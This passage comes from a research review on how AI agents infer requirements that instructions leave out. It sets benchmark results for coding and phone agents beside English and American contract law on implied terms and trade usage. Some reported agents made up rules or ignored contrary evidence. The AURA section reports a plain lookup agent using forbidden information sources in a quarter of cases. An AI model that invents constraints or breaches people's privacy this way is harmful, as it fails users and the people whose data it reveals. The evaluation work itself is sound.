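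| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1.6 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 60.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 81.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 78.1 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 82.8 |

Each of these models scored 53 to 67 percentage points lower at the first submission when the user gave the partial instruction instead of the full one. GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 64.1 to 10.9 per cent.

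The drop is this large partly because a task counts as a success only if the agent meets all five requirements. GPT-5.6-Sol met 88.8 per cent of individual requirements in the full condition and 48.8 per cent in the partial one. If it met each requirement independently of the others, it would meet all five in about 55 per cent of tasks in the full condition (0.888⁵) and about 3 per cent in the partial one (0.488⁵). The actual success rates are higher because failures cluster in some tasks. Across the eight models, the share of individual requirements met fell by 23 to 43 percentage points. The stricter measure seems fairer for something like the payment module, because a module that charges customers twice is of little use even if it meets the other four requirements.

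At the first submission, agents that treated the instruction as evidence met between 15.7 and 34.1 percentage points more of the requirements than agents that followed it literally. Kimi-K3 gained the most, rising from 34.7 to 68.8 per cent. This comparison shows how much inference contributes, because the literal agents were told not to infer. Adding the same prompt to an ordinary agent would probably help less, since an ordinary agent presumably already makes some of these inferences.

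The models had more trouble with unstated requirements on research tasks than on software tasks. On software tasks, the eight models met 56 to 81 per cent as many requirements with the partial instruction as with the full one. On research tasks, they met only 30 to 66 per cent as many. Liu and colleagues suggest that running software often reveals an unstated requirement, because a replay prints the error. An experiment with the wrong control group or measurement range still runs normally, so the agent has to find the requirement by reading the records.

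These results are easier to interpret than some others because agents could discover the requirements. When Huang and colleagues tested agents on AM-Bench, 76.5 per cent of runs completed the task and met the constraints when the instructions were complete, 33.7 per cent did so when the instructions mentioned the constraints vaguely, and none did when the instructions left them out. The last result may partly reflect a lack of evidence, since nothing guaranteed that an agent could find the missing constraints elsewhere.

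TiGanEval doesn't measure how often agents fail in ordinary work, because all its instructions are seriously incomplete by design. It also has no results for Claude, Gemini or GPT-6 series models.

### Does feedback or planning help?

In the partial condition, an agent could submit its work up to four times. After each failed submission, a simulated user described one visible consequence, such as a customer paying twice, without stating the rule behind it. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate rose from 10.9 to 29.7 per cent over the four submissions, and Kimi-K3's rose from 21.9 to 59.4 per cent. Even after four submissions, every model succeeded less often than it did in a single submission with the full instruction.

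Most of the improvement after the first submission came from the user's reports. Depending on the model, agents met 37.0 to 58.7 per cent of the reported requirements at the next submission, but they met at most 17.6 per cent of the remaining unstated requirements before the user reported a problem with them. Overall, agents still had not met 40 per cent of the reported requirements two submissions later. The same models met 84 per cent of these unmet requirements when the full instruction stated them, so they could mostly do the engineering once they knew what to do.

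Agents sometimes also have to infer a general rule from a specific complaint. In one task, the user reports that a program finished reading a response without releasing the connection, which could eventually leave no connections for other sites. The program actually needs to close a response when reading finishes, when it fails and when the caller abandons it halfway, and to refuse to read a closed response. Agents that fix only the reported path often test only that path too, so their own tests pass.

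The models handled Marek's task very differently. GPT-5.6-Luna met one of the five requirements in its first submission, then three, then four, then all five. It met one of these before Marek had complained about it, because it had addressed an earlier complaint by adopting the project's own rules for records. Kimi-K3 found two unstated requirements before receiving any feedback. GPT-5.6-Sol met two requirements at the start and never improved, and it twice resubmitted the same work.

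Liu and colleagues also tested a plan mode, in which the agent must investigate the project and write a plan before editing anything. It didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models they tested. The share of requirements met fell from 68.8 to 55.3 per cent for Kimi-K3 and from 66.3 to 55.0 per cent for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It rose from 41.6 to 45.9 per cent for GPT-5.6-Luna, but three repeat evaluations without plan mode averaged 44.7 per cent, so most of that gain could be noise. The agents often stopped investigating too early and then carried out an incomplete plan. The researchers tried only one simple plan mode, and one that makes the agent check each record might do better.

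### How agents misuse evidence

Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts in the partial condition, drawn from all twelve models, and assigned each a main cause.

| Main cause of failure | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The agent made up a rule and kept to it, although the project documented a different one | 25 |
| The agent ran a replay that printed the violation, but never fixed it | 21 |
| The agent fixed the reported case and missed the general rule | 11 |
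| The agent followed the user's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it | 10 |
| The agent never ran the test that would have settled the question | 5 |
| A repair broke a requirement that the agent had already met | 4 |
| The agent got stuck repeating itself, made invalid tool calls or ran out of budget | 24 |

The first five causes, which account for 72 of the 100 failures, involve misusing available evidence. In 21 attempts the agent's own replay had shown the problem, and only five attempts failed mainly because of a test the agent never ran. This suggests that giving agents access to more files wouldn't be enough, since they often don't revise their conclusions in light of evidence they already have. The smaller models mostly failed for more basic reasons. Of the 18 audited attempts by Qwen and Gemma models, 14 ended in loops or similar breakdowns.

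### How often do real instructions leave things out?

Liu and colleagues also studied 100 real sessions between people and coding agents, taken from a collection called SWE-chat. Annotators judged that in 56 per cent of them, the user's first instruction left out at least one requirement that later proved necessary. With 100 sessions, the margin of error is about ten points either way, but such omissions are clearly common.

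For the incomplete instructions, the annotators judged that an agent could have inferred in advance 52 per cent of the useful requirements that users added later. Even an agent that made all those inferences would have needed to ask the user about the other 48 per cent or wait for a correction.

The 52 per cent figure may overstate what an agent could have known at the start. The annotators counted everything that appeared in the session before the user raised the requirement, including errors and results from the agent's own work. Noticing a failed test and fixing the problem before the user complains is useful, but easier than anticipating the problem from the original project. The annotators also knew what the user eventually asked for, which may have made some requirements look more obvious than they were.

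### Everyday requests on a phone

Programmers leave detailed records, and a program can check whether code meets a requirement. Everyday requests depend more on judgements about what a reasonable person would expect. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models in a simulated iPhone, using 205 scenarios divided into four categories.

| Category | Scenarios | Example request | Unstated expectation |
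|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | 70 | Turn on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment | Emergency contacts can still get through |
| Catastrophic risk | 56 | Delete old documents to free up space | Active projects and files without backups stay |
| Privacy and security | 46 | Forward a project's emails to a new vendor | The vendor doesn't see internal comments on pricing |
| Accessibility | 33 | Set up video calling for a user with impaired vision | The display has larger text and high contrast |

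In one accessibility scenario, a user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague by sharing her pair of earphones, one each. Connecting the earphones would satisfy the literal request. But the phone is set to stereo, so each person would hear only one channel, and the volume balance is tilted heavily to the right. The agent has to check the audio settings, switch to mono and centre the balance. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent has to start it again.

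One language model simulates the phone by following written rules, and another checks the agent's actions and the final settings against a list of criteria. The agent passes a scenario only if it meets every criterion. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3 per cent of the scenarios and met 72.7 per cent of the criteria on average.

This pass rate doesn't show how often the model would mishandle an ordinary request, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter deliberately selected difficult scenarios. An AI system revised each draft scenario until a test model failed it or the system reached a limit on revisions. The researchers then kept a scenario only if at least one frontier model failed it and at least one passed it completely. Suppose a model handles 900 of 1,000 ordinary requests correctly, and a researcher builds a benchmark from the 100 failures and 100 of the successes. The model would score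 50 per cent on the benchmark, despite handling 90 per cent of ordinary requests correctly. The requirement that at least one model pass tends to raise scores, because it removes scenarios that every model failed.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 benchmark attempts that met some but not all of the criteria, in cases where the agent could have found the missing information. Agents often acted without looking for relevant context such as calendar conflicts. They also turned on a main feature without adjusting the settings it depended on, or changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary. Too little exploration seems to have been a bigger problem here than in TiGanEval, where agents more often had the evidence and misused it.

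The scenarios also depend on what the researchers thought users would expect. Two experts reviewed each one to exclude expectations that only its author would have, but Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that expectations differ between cultures and age groups. The agents also couldn't ask the user questions. Someone who wants complete silence during a medical appointment might not want the exception for emergency contacts, and a careful assistant could have asked.

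Labelbox's *Implicit intelligence* (2026), a public leaderboard from the two researchers' employer, covers more models. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 53.2 per cent. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.9 per cent, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 43.9 per cent, below the older GPT-5.2 Pro. The margins of error are almost seven points either way, so these declines may not be real, but the results don't show steady progress between versions. The leaderboard has no models from the second half of 2026.

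Even the top models missed some fairly simple clues. In one scenario, a user wants to delete old interview recordings, and four of the six are past the 90-day limit for keeping them. Two of those four are attached to unfinished tasks in the user's reminders. Gemini 3 Flash, which passed only 30.2 per cent of scenarios overall, checked the reminders and kept the two files. GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 looked only at the dates and deleted all four.

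### Estimating the need behind a question

If agents explore too little, a developer could make them consider what the user might need before they answer. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. For example, someone asks where Lin Wei is. The literal answer is that she is in the café, but they may want to know whether she is free to talk. AURA lists such possible needs and gives the question a gap score from 0 to 1, which is higher when the literal answer is less likely to be enough. The score limits how many times the agent may look up hidden information before it answers. The question about Lin Wei scores 0.6, which allows three lookups, and the agent stops after two because it has learned that she is busy.

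Li and colleagues tested AURA on 100 questions in a simulated town. A language model judged how well each answer covered the unstated need, on a scale from 0 to 1. AURA averaged 0.804, compared with 0.733 for an agent that could look things up but didn't first estimate the need, and 0.223 for one that answered only the literal question. AURA improved most on questions about whether someone was available, but did slightly worse than the lookup agent on questions about people's hidden goals.

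AURA's advantage over the ordinary lookup agent is therefore small, and not all of its design contributed to that advantage. AURA also recommends which information to look up, but it scored higher, at 0.827, when the researchers removed those recommendations and kept only the limit on lookups. The gap score was useful for deciding whether to look anything up, but it didn't predict how much lookups would help, since questions with high gap scores benefited less from AURA than questions with low ones.

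Although AURA's answers covered more needs, human raters judged them less factually accurate than the ordinary lookup agent's, apparently because AURA added more unsupported detail. AURA also brought no measurable gain on three outside benchmarks. The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model, both to answer the questions and to judge the answers. The town has only five characters, whose hidden moods and plans follow fixed rules.

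AURA also earns credit on the score for unstated needs when it reports that Lin Wei is busy or in a bad mood, whether or not she would want others to know. Her privacy is also an unstated expectation, and it can conflict with what the person asking wants. Li and colleagues tested privacy separately on 30 factual questions, where AURA never used a forbidden source of information and an ordinary lookup agent did so in 25.6 per cent of cases.

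### Newer models

Models released later in 2026 work better from short instructions but still fail often. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has 100 tasks based on real changes to 12 open-source software projects, with instructions that resemble messages between colleagues. One task is to find and fix the cause of a database backlog that grows for hours until somebody restarts the system.

Under the benchmark, a solution is basic if it passes all the tests of whether the code works, and tasteful if it also follows the project's existing practices, avoids unnecessary code and compares reasonably well with an expert's solution. Claude Opus 5.5 produced a basic solution in 61.8 per cent of runs and a tasteful one in 39.3 per cent. The figures were 60 and 36.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, and 57.9 and 34.7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1. For the older Claude Opus 4.7 they were 46.8 and 18.1 per cent,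 so the share of tasteful solutions more than doubled from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5.5.

In more than a fifth of its runs, then, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote code that worked but fell short on at least one measure of quality. In some of those runs, it probably missed conventions that an experienced colleague would have picked up from the surrounding code, while in others the code may just have been long-winded. Snorkel AI notes that its tests of whether code works may also cover important practices that the instructions leave out. Unlike TiGanEval, the benchmark doesn't test the same agents with complete instructions, so its results don't show how many failures came from missing an unstated requirement and how many from the difficulty of the programming.

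## How do courts decide what a contract silently includes?

A coding agent has no fixed rule for how much weight to give its user's explanation and a log that contradicts it. Courts face similar conflicts between what people wrote and what they evidently do, and they resolve them in a settled order. A court first works out what the express terms mean and whether they answer the disputed question. If they leave a gap, the court asks whether it may add a term and what evidence it may use. If practice and words conflict, the court applies a ranking to decide which prevails. English and American courts both roughly follow this order, but American courts admit evidence of practice much earlier, while they are still interpreting the words.

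### Reading the express terms

The first step can decide a case by itself. In *Express and Implied Terms in Contracts*, a lecture he gave as President of the UK Supreme Court, Neuberger (2016) describes a dispute over holiday plots on the Welsh coast. The tenants had agreed to a service charge of £90 in the first year, rising by 10 per cent a year. On a lease from 1980, the charge had passed £2,500 by 2015 and would pass £550,000 by 2072. The tenants argued that the clause set only a maximum. Most of the judges reluctantly disagreed, because the words were clear and a court may not use hindsight to decide what made commercial sense. Inflation was well above 10 per cent when most of the tenants signed, so the clause looked less foolish then.

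An English court asks what a reasonable person with the parties' background knowledge would have understood the contract's words to mean. It considers the rest of the document, the purpose of the clause, the facts both parties knew and commercial common sense. It ignores their negotiations and their behaviour after signing, though Chinese, French and German law all allow both as evidence. Neuberger defends excluding negotiations because evidence of them is expensive to collect, seldom helps, makes outcomes harder to predict, and may be unfair to someone who later takes over the contract without knowing about them.

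### When does an English court add a term?

English law has two main kinds of implied term. One kind, terms implied in law, belongs to every contract of a certain type, such as employment contracts or leases of flats in a block. *Belize It or Not* (2016), an article in the *Modern Law Review*, describes these terms as default rules. Some come from judges and others from Parliament. No5's *Silence can be dangerous* (2023), a commentary from a barristers' chambers, gives the Sale of Goods Act 1979 and the Consumer Rights Act 2015 as examples and lists custom as a further source. A trader cannot contract out of the 2015 Act's terms on the quality of goods, so those terms are immutable rules.

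A court adds a term implied in fact to give effect to what the parties to a particular contract presumably intended, and the classic ground for doing so is business necessity. In *The Moorcock* (1889), a wharf owner on the Thames had agreed to let a steamship unload at his jetty, where both sides knew the ship would rest on the riverbed at low tide. The ship settled on hard, uneven ground and was damaged. The contract had no term about the riverbed, but without one the shipowner would have been paying for a berth that might wreck the ship. The Court of Appeal implied a duty to take reasonable care to find out whether the riverbed was safe. It did not imply a guarantee of safety, which would have gone further than necessary.

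The other classic test comes from *Shirlaw v Southern Foundries* (1939). Lord Justice MacKinnon imagined an officious bystander who interrupts the negotiations to suggest an extra clause. The court implies the term only if both parties would have silenced him with "a common 'Oh, of course!'" The owner and the hired carrier would both have said this if he had asked whether the carrier should walk round a vase, but they might have argued if he had asked who pays for the time the detour takes. The test therefore supplies only terms the parties would have agreed to at once, which rules out terms on many of the questions that end up in court.

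In 1977 the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, combined these tests into five requirements. An implied term had to be reasonable, necessary for the contract to work as a business arrangement, so obvious that it went without saying, capable of clear expression and consistent with the express terms. The Supreme Court revised these requirements in *Marks and Spencer v BNP Paribas* (2015). Neuberger explains that a term need only be necessary or obvious, though it will normally be both. Reasonableness adds almost nothing, since a necessary or obvious term is very unlikely to be unreasonable.

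The facts of the case show that a court won't imply a term just because it is reasonable. Marks and Spencer paid its rent quarterly in advance and had a right to end its lease early. According to Litigation Letter's *Supreme Court's latest word on implied terms*, the lease ended on 24 January 2012, but the company had paid for the quarter from 25 December to 24 March. It sought a refund for the last 60 of those 91 days. A refund might have been fair, but the lease worked without one, and English law had long allowed landlords to keep rent that fell due in advance. The court declined to assume that the parties to a detailed commercial lease had silently agreed otherwise.

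These tests depend on what reasonable people in the parties' position would have answered, so nobody has to prove what the actual parties had in mind. Oddly, a court that may not hear about the negotiations might imply a term that the parties had discussed and rejected, such as a refund clause. Neuberger first thought that negotiations were inadmissible here too, but on reflection was no longer confident of this.

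Judges also disagree about whether adding a term differs from interpreting the contract. In a 2009 Privy Council case, Lord Hoffmann wrote that an implied term only spells out what the document already means. On this view, the only question is how a reasonable reader would understand the whole document against its background. The Supreme Court preferred to keep adding terms separate from interpretation, because it worried that judges who merged them would forget that the test for adding a term is much stricter. A new term must be necessary or obvious, while interpretation requires only the best reading of the words. A court also needs to interpret the express terms first, because otherwise it cannot tell whether a proposed term contradicts them.

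### Silence that leaves no gap

A contract can deal with an event without mentioning it. The UK Supreme Court's *Barton and others v Morris and another* (2023) concerned an oral agreement about Nash House, a property in London. Barton had lost £1.2 million in deposits and expenses on two failed attempts to buy it from the company that owned it, Foxpace. Foxpace then promised to pay him £1.2 million if he introduced a buyer who paid £6.5 million. Barton found a buyer, and the lawyers prepared documents for a sale at £6.55 million. The price then fell to £6 million because the property turned out to be in an area reserved for a new railway. The agreement didn't mention a sale below £6.5 million.

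Barton asked for a reasonable fee, which the trial judge valued at £435,000. Three of the five Supreme Court judges held that he was owed nothing. According to the passage quoted in Mondaq's *Barton v Morris where contract ends and unjust enrichment begins*, parties who state when a payment falls due "necessarily exclude any obligation to pay" otherwise. The majority read "if the price is £6.5 million" as "only if", so that at any other price Barton was owed neither the £1.2 million nor any other fee for the introduction.

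Barton's other arguments failed for related reasons. The bystander test did not help him because there was no particular lower fee that both sides would obviously have accepted. The agreement could also work as a gamble in which he might recover his losses if the price was high enough. Courts do imply a commission into informal contracts between sellers and estate agents, but the majority thought this contract was different because Barton was not an estate agent and his promised fee was almost three times what the introduction was worth. He also relied on unjust enrichment, the law that makes people pay for benefits they have no right to keep, but the majority refused to use it to get round a contract that was still in force.

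The dissenting judges, Lord Leggatt and Lord Burrows, thought the law implied a reasonable fee for the introduction. In their view, the £6.5 million condition applied only to the £1.2 million payment and left open what Barton should receive if the sale price was lower. The judges therefore disagreed first about whether the contract had a gap, and only then about how to fill it.

Both readings seem possible. Leaving tax aside, Foxpace would have kept £5.3 million from a sale at £6.5 million after paying Barton, whereas it kept the full £6 million from the actual sale. The lower price left it £700,000 better off, and it is hard to imagine that either side planned this. But Barton had a chance of £1.2 million for work worth £435,000, so he may well have accepted the risk of getting nothing. *Implied terms and commission agreements*, a Cambridge case note, reports that the trial judge awarded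 him nothing, while all three Court of Appeal judges would have paid him. Barton ultimately lost, although five of the nine judges who heard the case across all the courts would have given him a fee.

Singapore's courts will imply a term only if, as a first requirement, the gap in the contract arose because the parties did not contemplate the problem, Neuberger reports. If the parties saw the problem and chose to leave it open, the court will not imply a term. The rule takes account of why the parties were silent, which a contract's wording often doesn't reveal.

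English decisions since *Barton* have mostly kept the threshold high. In *King Crude v Ridgebury*, which the Supreme Court decided in November 2025, three buyers had each agreed to pay a 10 per cent deposit on a ship. The deposits came to about $4.9 million in total, based on the prices in Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *King Crude Carriers SA and Others v Ridgebury November LLC and Others*. The money was to go into accounts at a law firm, but the buyers refused to provide the documents the firm needed to open them, according to Haynes Boone's *Wrapping up Mackay v Dick* (2025).

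The sellers claimed the deposits as a debt, arguing that the law should treat the accounts as open because the buyers' own breach had kept them closed. Mondaq's *Supreme Court finds there is no principle in English law* reports that the Supreme Court rejected this argument as a fiction. The court also declined to reach the same result through an implied term. The sellers could still claim damages, but only for what they had lost, whereas a debt claim would have given them the full deposits.

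In another 2025 case, *The Maltese Falcon*, Leonis bought a yacht from Pleon under two linked agreements and had to return it 13 days later, in full working order, for Pleon to use. The yacht had a defect that would have taken weeks or months to repair. According to Mondaq's *Appeal against an arbitral award and implied terms in commercial contracts*, most of the arbitrators sympathised with Leonis, which had been able to test the yacht at sea for only four hours. They implied a condition that Leonis had to return a working yacht only if Pleon had maintained it properly before the sale. The dissenting arbitrator thought this contradicted Leonis's express promise. The Commercial Court also refused to imply the condition because, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Commercial Court finds no implied term necessary to give business efficacy* explains, the contract had already allocated the risk.

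But the threshold can be met. Tesco had promised some employees extra "retained pay", and their contracts also let it dismiss them on notice. In 2024, the Supreme Court interpreted the promise as lasting for as long as an employee stayed in the same role. JD Supra's *Tesco Express and implied terms put paid to firing and rehiring* explains that the court then implied a term preventing Tesco from dismissing these employees in order to rehire them on lower pay. The implied term limited Tesco's express power to dismiss, but without it Tesco could have ended the promised pay whenever it liked. The case shows that courts applying the "no contradiction" requirement can still judge which express term matters more.

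Two UK Supreme Court decisions from 2026 concern the earlier step of interpretation. *Providence Building Services Limited v Hexagon Housing Association Limited* deals with a termination clause in a standard building contract, and *Great Asia Maritime Limited v Orion Shipping and Trading LLC* deals with a clause in a standard form for selling ships.

### The American ranking

American law gives practice a much larger role in sales of goods. The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) is a model statute that the states have enacted with some variations. New York's version of section 1-303, *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (New York State Senate, 2014), defines the three kinds of practice named in its title and ranks them below express terms. The UCC's official comments rank the law's general default rules below all three.

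| Rank | Source | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Express terms | What the parties stated in words |
| 2 | Course of performance | Conduct under the present contract, where it calls for repeated performance and the other party knew of the conduct, could have objected and accepted it |
| 3 | Course of dealing | Conduct in the same parties' earlier transactions, if it fairly shows a common understanding |
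| 4 | Trade usage | A practice so regular in a place or trade that the parties may expect it to apply to this transaction |
| 5 | General default rules | The law's standard answer where there is no such understanding |

Of the three kinds of practice, those more specific to the contract are better evidence of what the parties agreed. If a baker has accepted milk at 7 a.m. every day under the present contract, that is better evidence of the agreed time than a 6 a.m. delivery under last year's contract, which is better evidence than a custom among the town's bakers. English courts interpreting the contract would ignore the baker's conduct after signing. The UCC treats that conduct as the best guide, on the reasoning that the parties know best what they meant.

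However, a court may use this ranking only after trying to avoid a conflict. Section 1-303 requires it to read the express terms and the practice as consistent "whenever reasonable". Practice can give the terms a special meaning, supplement them, or qualify them. Open Casebook's *Interpretation* reproduces a companion section that lets practice explain or supplement a document even if its words are unambiguous and the parties intended it as the final statement of their agreement.

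In a Georgia case about children's clothes, for example, the contract required delivery in "June-Aug." The seller thought it could ship everything at the end of August. The buyer offered evidence that in this trade the phrase meant large shipments in June and July, with about 20 per cent left for August. Trade practice gave an ordinary phrase a more precise meaning. Using practice to reduce what the words appear to give one party is harder to justify.

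### Asphalt in Hawaii

*Nanakuli Paving and Rock Company v. Shell Oil Company* (1981), decided by the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, is a well-known example of this second use. Nanakuli was the second-largest paving contractor in Hawaii and bought all its asphalt from Shell. Their 1969 contract set the price at "Shell's Posted Price at time of delivery". On 4 January 1974, Nanakuli received a letter raising the price from $44 to $76 a ton, effective 1 January. It had already committed 7,200 tons to projects based on the old price and asked Shell to supply that asphalt at $44, but Shell refused.

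Nanakuli argued that suppliers to the paving trade on Oahu, where it worked, always gave price protection, meaning they kept the old price for work a contractor had already bid on. Governments awarded the largest paving contracts and would not let contractors pass on increases in material costs, so a contractor without price protection could lose a great deal of money if prices rose between bidding and paving. Two suppliers of crushed rock had given this protection since the early 1960s or before, often relying only on a contractor's word for how much it had bid. Chevron, the only other asphalt supplier, had protected 12,000 tons for Nanakuli's main competitor in March 1969, although their written contract did not mention the practice.

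Shell had done the same for Nanakuli both previous times it raised prices under the contract. It kept charging Nanakuli the old price for four months after the increase from $35 to $40 in September 1970, and for three months after the increase to $44 in January 1971.

The jury awarded Nanakuli $220,800, slightly less than the full price increase of $32 a ton on 7,200 tons ($230,400). The trial judge overturned the verdict, largely because Nanakuli had not complied with a letter Shell sent in November 1970. The letter announced the end of price protection and asked customers to sign a supply contract within 15 days of winning a project. The judge also thought the price clause was unambiguous. The Ninth Circuit reinstated the verdict. It pointed out that signing such a contract would not have helped if the price rose between the bid and the award, and that Shell could not cancel price protection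 by letter if the 1969 agreement included it. The appeal judges had to decide only whether reasonable jurors could have found that Shell had agreed to price protection.

Shell first argued that the practices of rock suppliers were irrelevant to a company that sold asphalt. The court replied that a usage can bind anyone who should know about it, and that Shell could hardly have been unaware of this one. Nanakuli was almost Shell's only customer on the island. Shell's local representative visited Nanakuli's offices at least weekly, sometimes helped prepare its bids, and attended some of the contract awards.

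Shell also argued that it had held its prices in 1970 and 1971 as a favour, without accepting any duty to do so. This argument has some force, because holding the prices cost Shell only about $21,000, less than a tenth of what was at stake in 1974. Nanakuli bought 3,300 tons at $5 below the new price and then 1,100 tons at $4 below it. The evidence against Shell was an internal memo from 1970, in which a manager who had negotiated the contract told the local representative to try to "bargain" over how long to keep the old price if he could not convince Nanakuli to pay the new one. The court thought this suggested that Shell believed it owed some protection, and left the question to the jury.

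By 1974 that manager had retired. The officials who rejected Nanakuli's request had never seen the contracts before they met Nanakuli's representative. They required written proof of earlier price protection, and they searched the files instead of asking the Shell employee who had dealt with Nanakuli for a decade. They had the wording but not the context that had built up around it, like the agents that followed an instruction literally.

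Shell finally argued that price protection contradicted the price clause, so the clause should prevail. The court held that a practice may qualify an express term unless it totally negates the term. Price protection only made an exception to the clause, for tonnage already committed when the price went up, whereas letting the buyer set the price would have negated the clause.

### Did practice override the words?

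The main objection to the total negation test is that it leaves express terms with very little of the priority the UCC gives them. The statute requires courts to decide whether it is reasonable to read the words and the practice as consistent. Under the total negation test, a practice can override a clause in the situation in dispute as long as the clause still applies in some other situation.

The words "at time of delivery" in the price clause matter only when the price changes between Nanakuli's bid and Shell's delivery. If the price rises, which is when a seller most needs the clause, price protection reverses their effect for work Nanakuli has already committed to. The words still apply if the price falls, or if Nanakuli orders asphalt for work it has not yet bid for. The court was therefore right that the exception did not negate the whole clause, though the exception removed much of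 the clause's value to Shell.

Other courts have been stricter. The Ninth Circuit discusses a New York case in which a petrol company could end a dealer's franchise on 90 days' notice. The dealer claimed that companies in the trade ended franchises only for good cause, but the court refused to add that requirement to the clause. In two other cases, the contract stated a fixed quantity and the buyer argued that the trade treated such quantities as estimates. A federal appeals court let one buyer try to prove this, while a court in Georgia rejected the other's evidence as plainly inconsistent with the contract. The Ninth Circuit thought the differences between the two contracts were very minor. Decisions like these give parties little help in predicting whether a court will enforce their contract as written.

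The trial judge in *Nanakuli* had put the objection more simply, asking why nobody wrote price protection into the contract if it was so important. The Ninth Circuit answered that close business partners may well leave such things unwritten, and that what a trade leaves out of its contracts can itself be part of the practice. The UCC's official comments support this approach. Under them, courts assume that the parties took their practices for granted unless the parties "carefully negated" them, and the Ninth Circuit held that a standard clause describing the document as the whole agreement would not be enough to do so. A seller who wants to charge the price as written has to state in the contract that no price protection applies.

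This requires the party who wants a literal reading to say so, which seems fair to a company that knows the trade well but harder on a newcomer. The court noted that the party relying on a usage has to prove it as a fact and that other members of the trade can contradict the claim, which guards against invented customs. Section 1-303 now also requires the party relying on a usage to give the other side enough notice to prevent unfair surprise. Judge Kennedy agreed with the result but warned separately that juries should not derive a specific term like price protection from a general idea of good faith. They would need a well-established custom or some other objective standard of which the parties had clear notice.

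The evidence in *Nanakuli* seems strong enough to support the verdict. Shell could not name any supplier that had refused price protection to an Oahu paving contractor before 1974. But the total negation test would also admit much weaker practices, and scholars have since questioned how often trade usages exist in the form that courts assume. Under a better test, courts might consider how much of the clause's purpose survives the exception, as well as whether the clause still applies in some cases.

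### International rules

Article 9 of the UN convention on international sales of goods binds the parties to usages they have agreed to and practices they have established between themselves. Unless they agree otherwise, it also binds them to usages they knew or ought to have known about, if those usages are widely known and regularly observed in their branch of international trade. According to an early commentary on Trans-Lex, the convention is much less detailed than the UCC but has obvious parallels with it.

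The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules that parties and arbitrators can adopt, also cover omitted terms. If the parties have not agreed on a term that is important to their rights and duties, the court or arbitrator supplies one that is appropriate in the circumstances. Relevant factors include the parties' intention, the nature and purpose of the contract, good faith and reasonableness. It is much easier to show that a term is appropriate than that it is necessary or obvious. Barton might have done better under this rule, but only if the tribunal had first accepted that his agreement contained a gap.

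### A ranking or a single number?

RLSP, the algorithm that infers preferences from the state of a room, adds the two rewards together, weighted by λ, rather than ranking their sources, so a large enough gain on one side always outweighs the other. With λ at 1 and a penalty of 1.2 points for breaking the vase, the robot goes round the vase if the detour means one fewer box, but straight through if it means two fewer. Courts don't decide what a contract includes this way. If Shell owed Nanakuli price protection, the duty applied whether the price rose by $4 or $32, and the size of the increase affected only the damages.

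Copying the legal ranking into the robot would make it behave worse. If the specified reward always came first, the robot would break the vase to move one extra box, and the inferred reward would matter only when two plans moved the same number of boxes. Express terms can safely come first in law because they leave many questions open, and because American courts use practice to interpret them before applying the ranking. A reward function gives every outcome a number, so it leaves no gaps for the inferred reward to fill.

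Like the court, the robot needs to work out what the instruction means before giving it priority. Jeon and colleagues' framework allows this because it treats the specified reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations she had in mind. A reward of one point per box would then be good evidence of what she wanted in an empty room, but weak evidence of what she wanted in a room with vases.

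In practice, courts also weigh the strength of a practice. When the Ninth Circuit compared the two cases about quantities, it thought the outcome should depend less on small differences in wording and more on how strong the evidence of the usage was and whether the parties should have known about it. A strong practice is thus more likely to count as consistent with the words, but once a court finds a conflict, the words prevail however strong the practice is. The UCC doesn't specify how strong the practice has to be, so juries and judges decide that case by case, and an appeals court can review their reasons. A designer who sets λ has to decide how much weight to give a practice in advance, for every situation the robot may meet.

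## What does an existing practice prove about what people want or owe?

The weight a practice deserves depends on why people follow it, which is often unclear from the practice alone. Suppose a buyer has paid every monthly bill ten days late for a year and the seller has never complained. Or suppose a vase has stood unbroken in a busy room for that long. Each arrangement has at least six possible explanations.

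| Explanation | The seller accepts late payment because | The vase is intact because |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Payment on the 10th suits her own accounts | People in the room like it |
| Obligation | She thinks the contract allows it | Their lease makes them pay for damage |
| Habit | Her clerk has always processed it that way | They have always walked along the other wall |
| Courtesy | She wants to keep the buyer's goodwill | A colleague is fond of it |
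| Inability | She can't afford to lose the buyer | It is bolted to a high shelf |
| Chance | Nobody happened to check the dates | Nobody happened to bump into it |

When a seller accepts late payments without objecting, her silence is good evidence of what the contract means if she thought it allowed them, but shows little about its meaning if she was afraid of losing her biggest customer.

### Favours between merchants

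Courtesy is especially hard to tell from obligation because merchants who want to keep doing business with each other have good reason to be generous. *Merchant law in a merchant court* (1996), by the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein, distinguishes two kinds of norm. Merchants follow relationship-preserving norms while they hope to keep dealing with each other, but they would want an outsider to apply end-game norms once the relationship is over.

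The seller may accept late payment because next year's orders are worth far more to her than ten days' interest. If the buyer then moves to a competitor and the buyer and seller end up in court over the last bill, she no longer has that reason. She may have wanted a strict payment date in the contract for this situation, while intending to be relaxed about it until then. Bernstein concludes, contrary to what the UCC's drafters had assumed, that there is no necessary connection between how parties behave and what they meant by their written terms.

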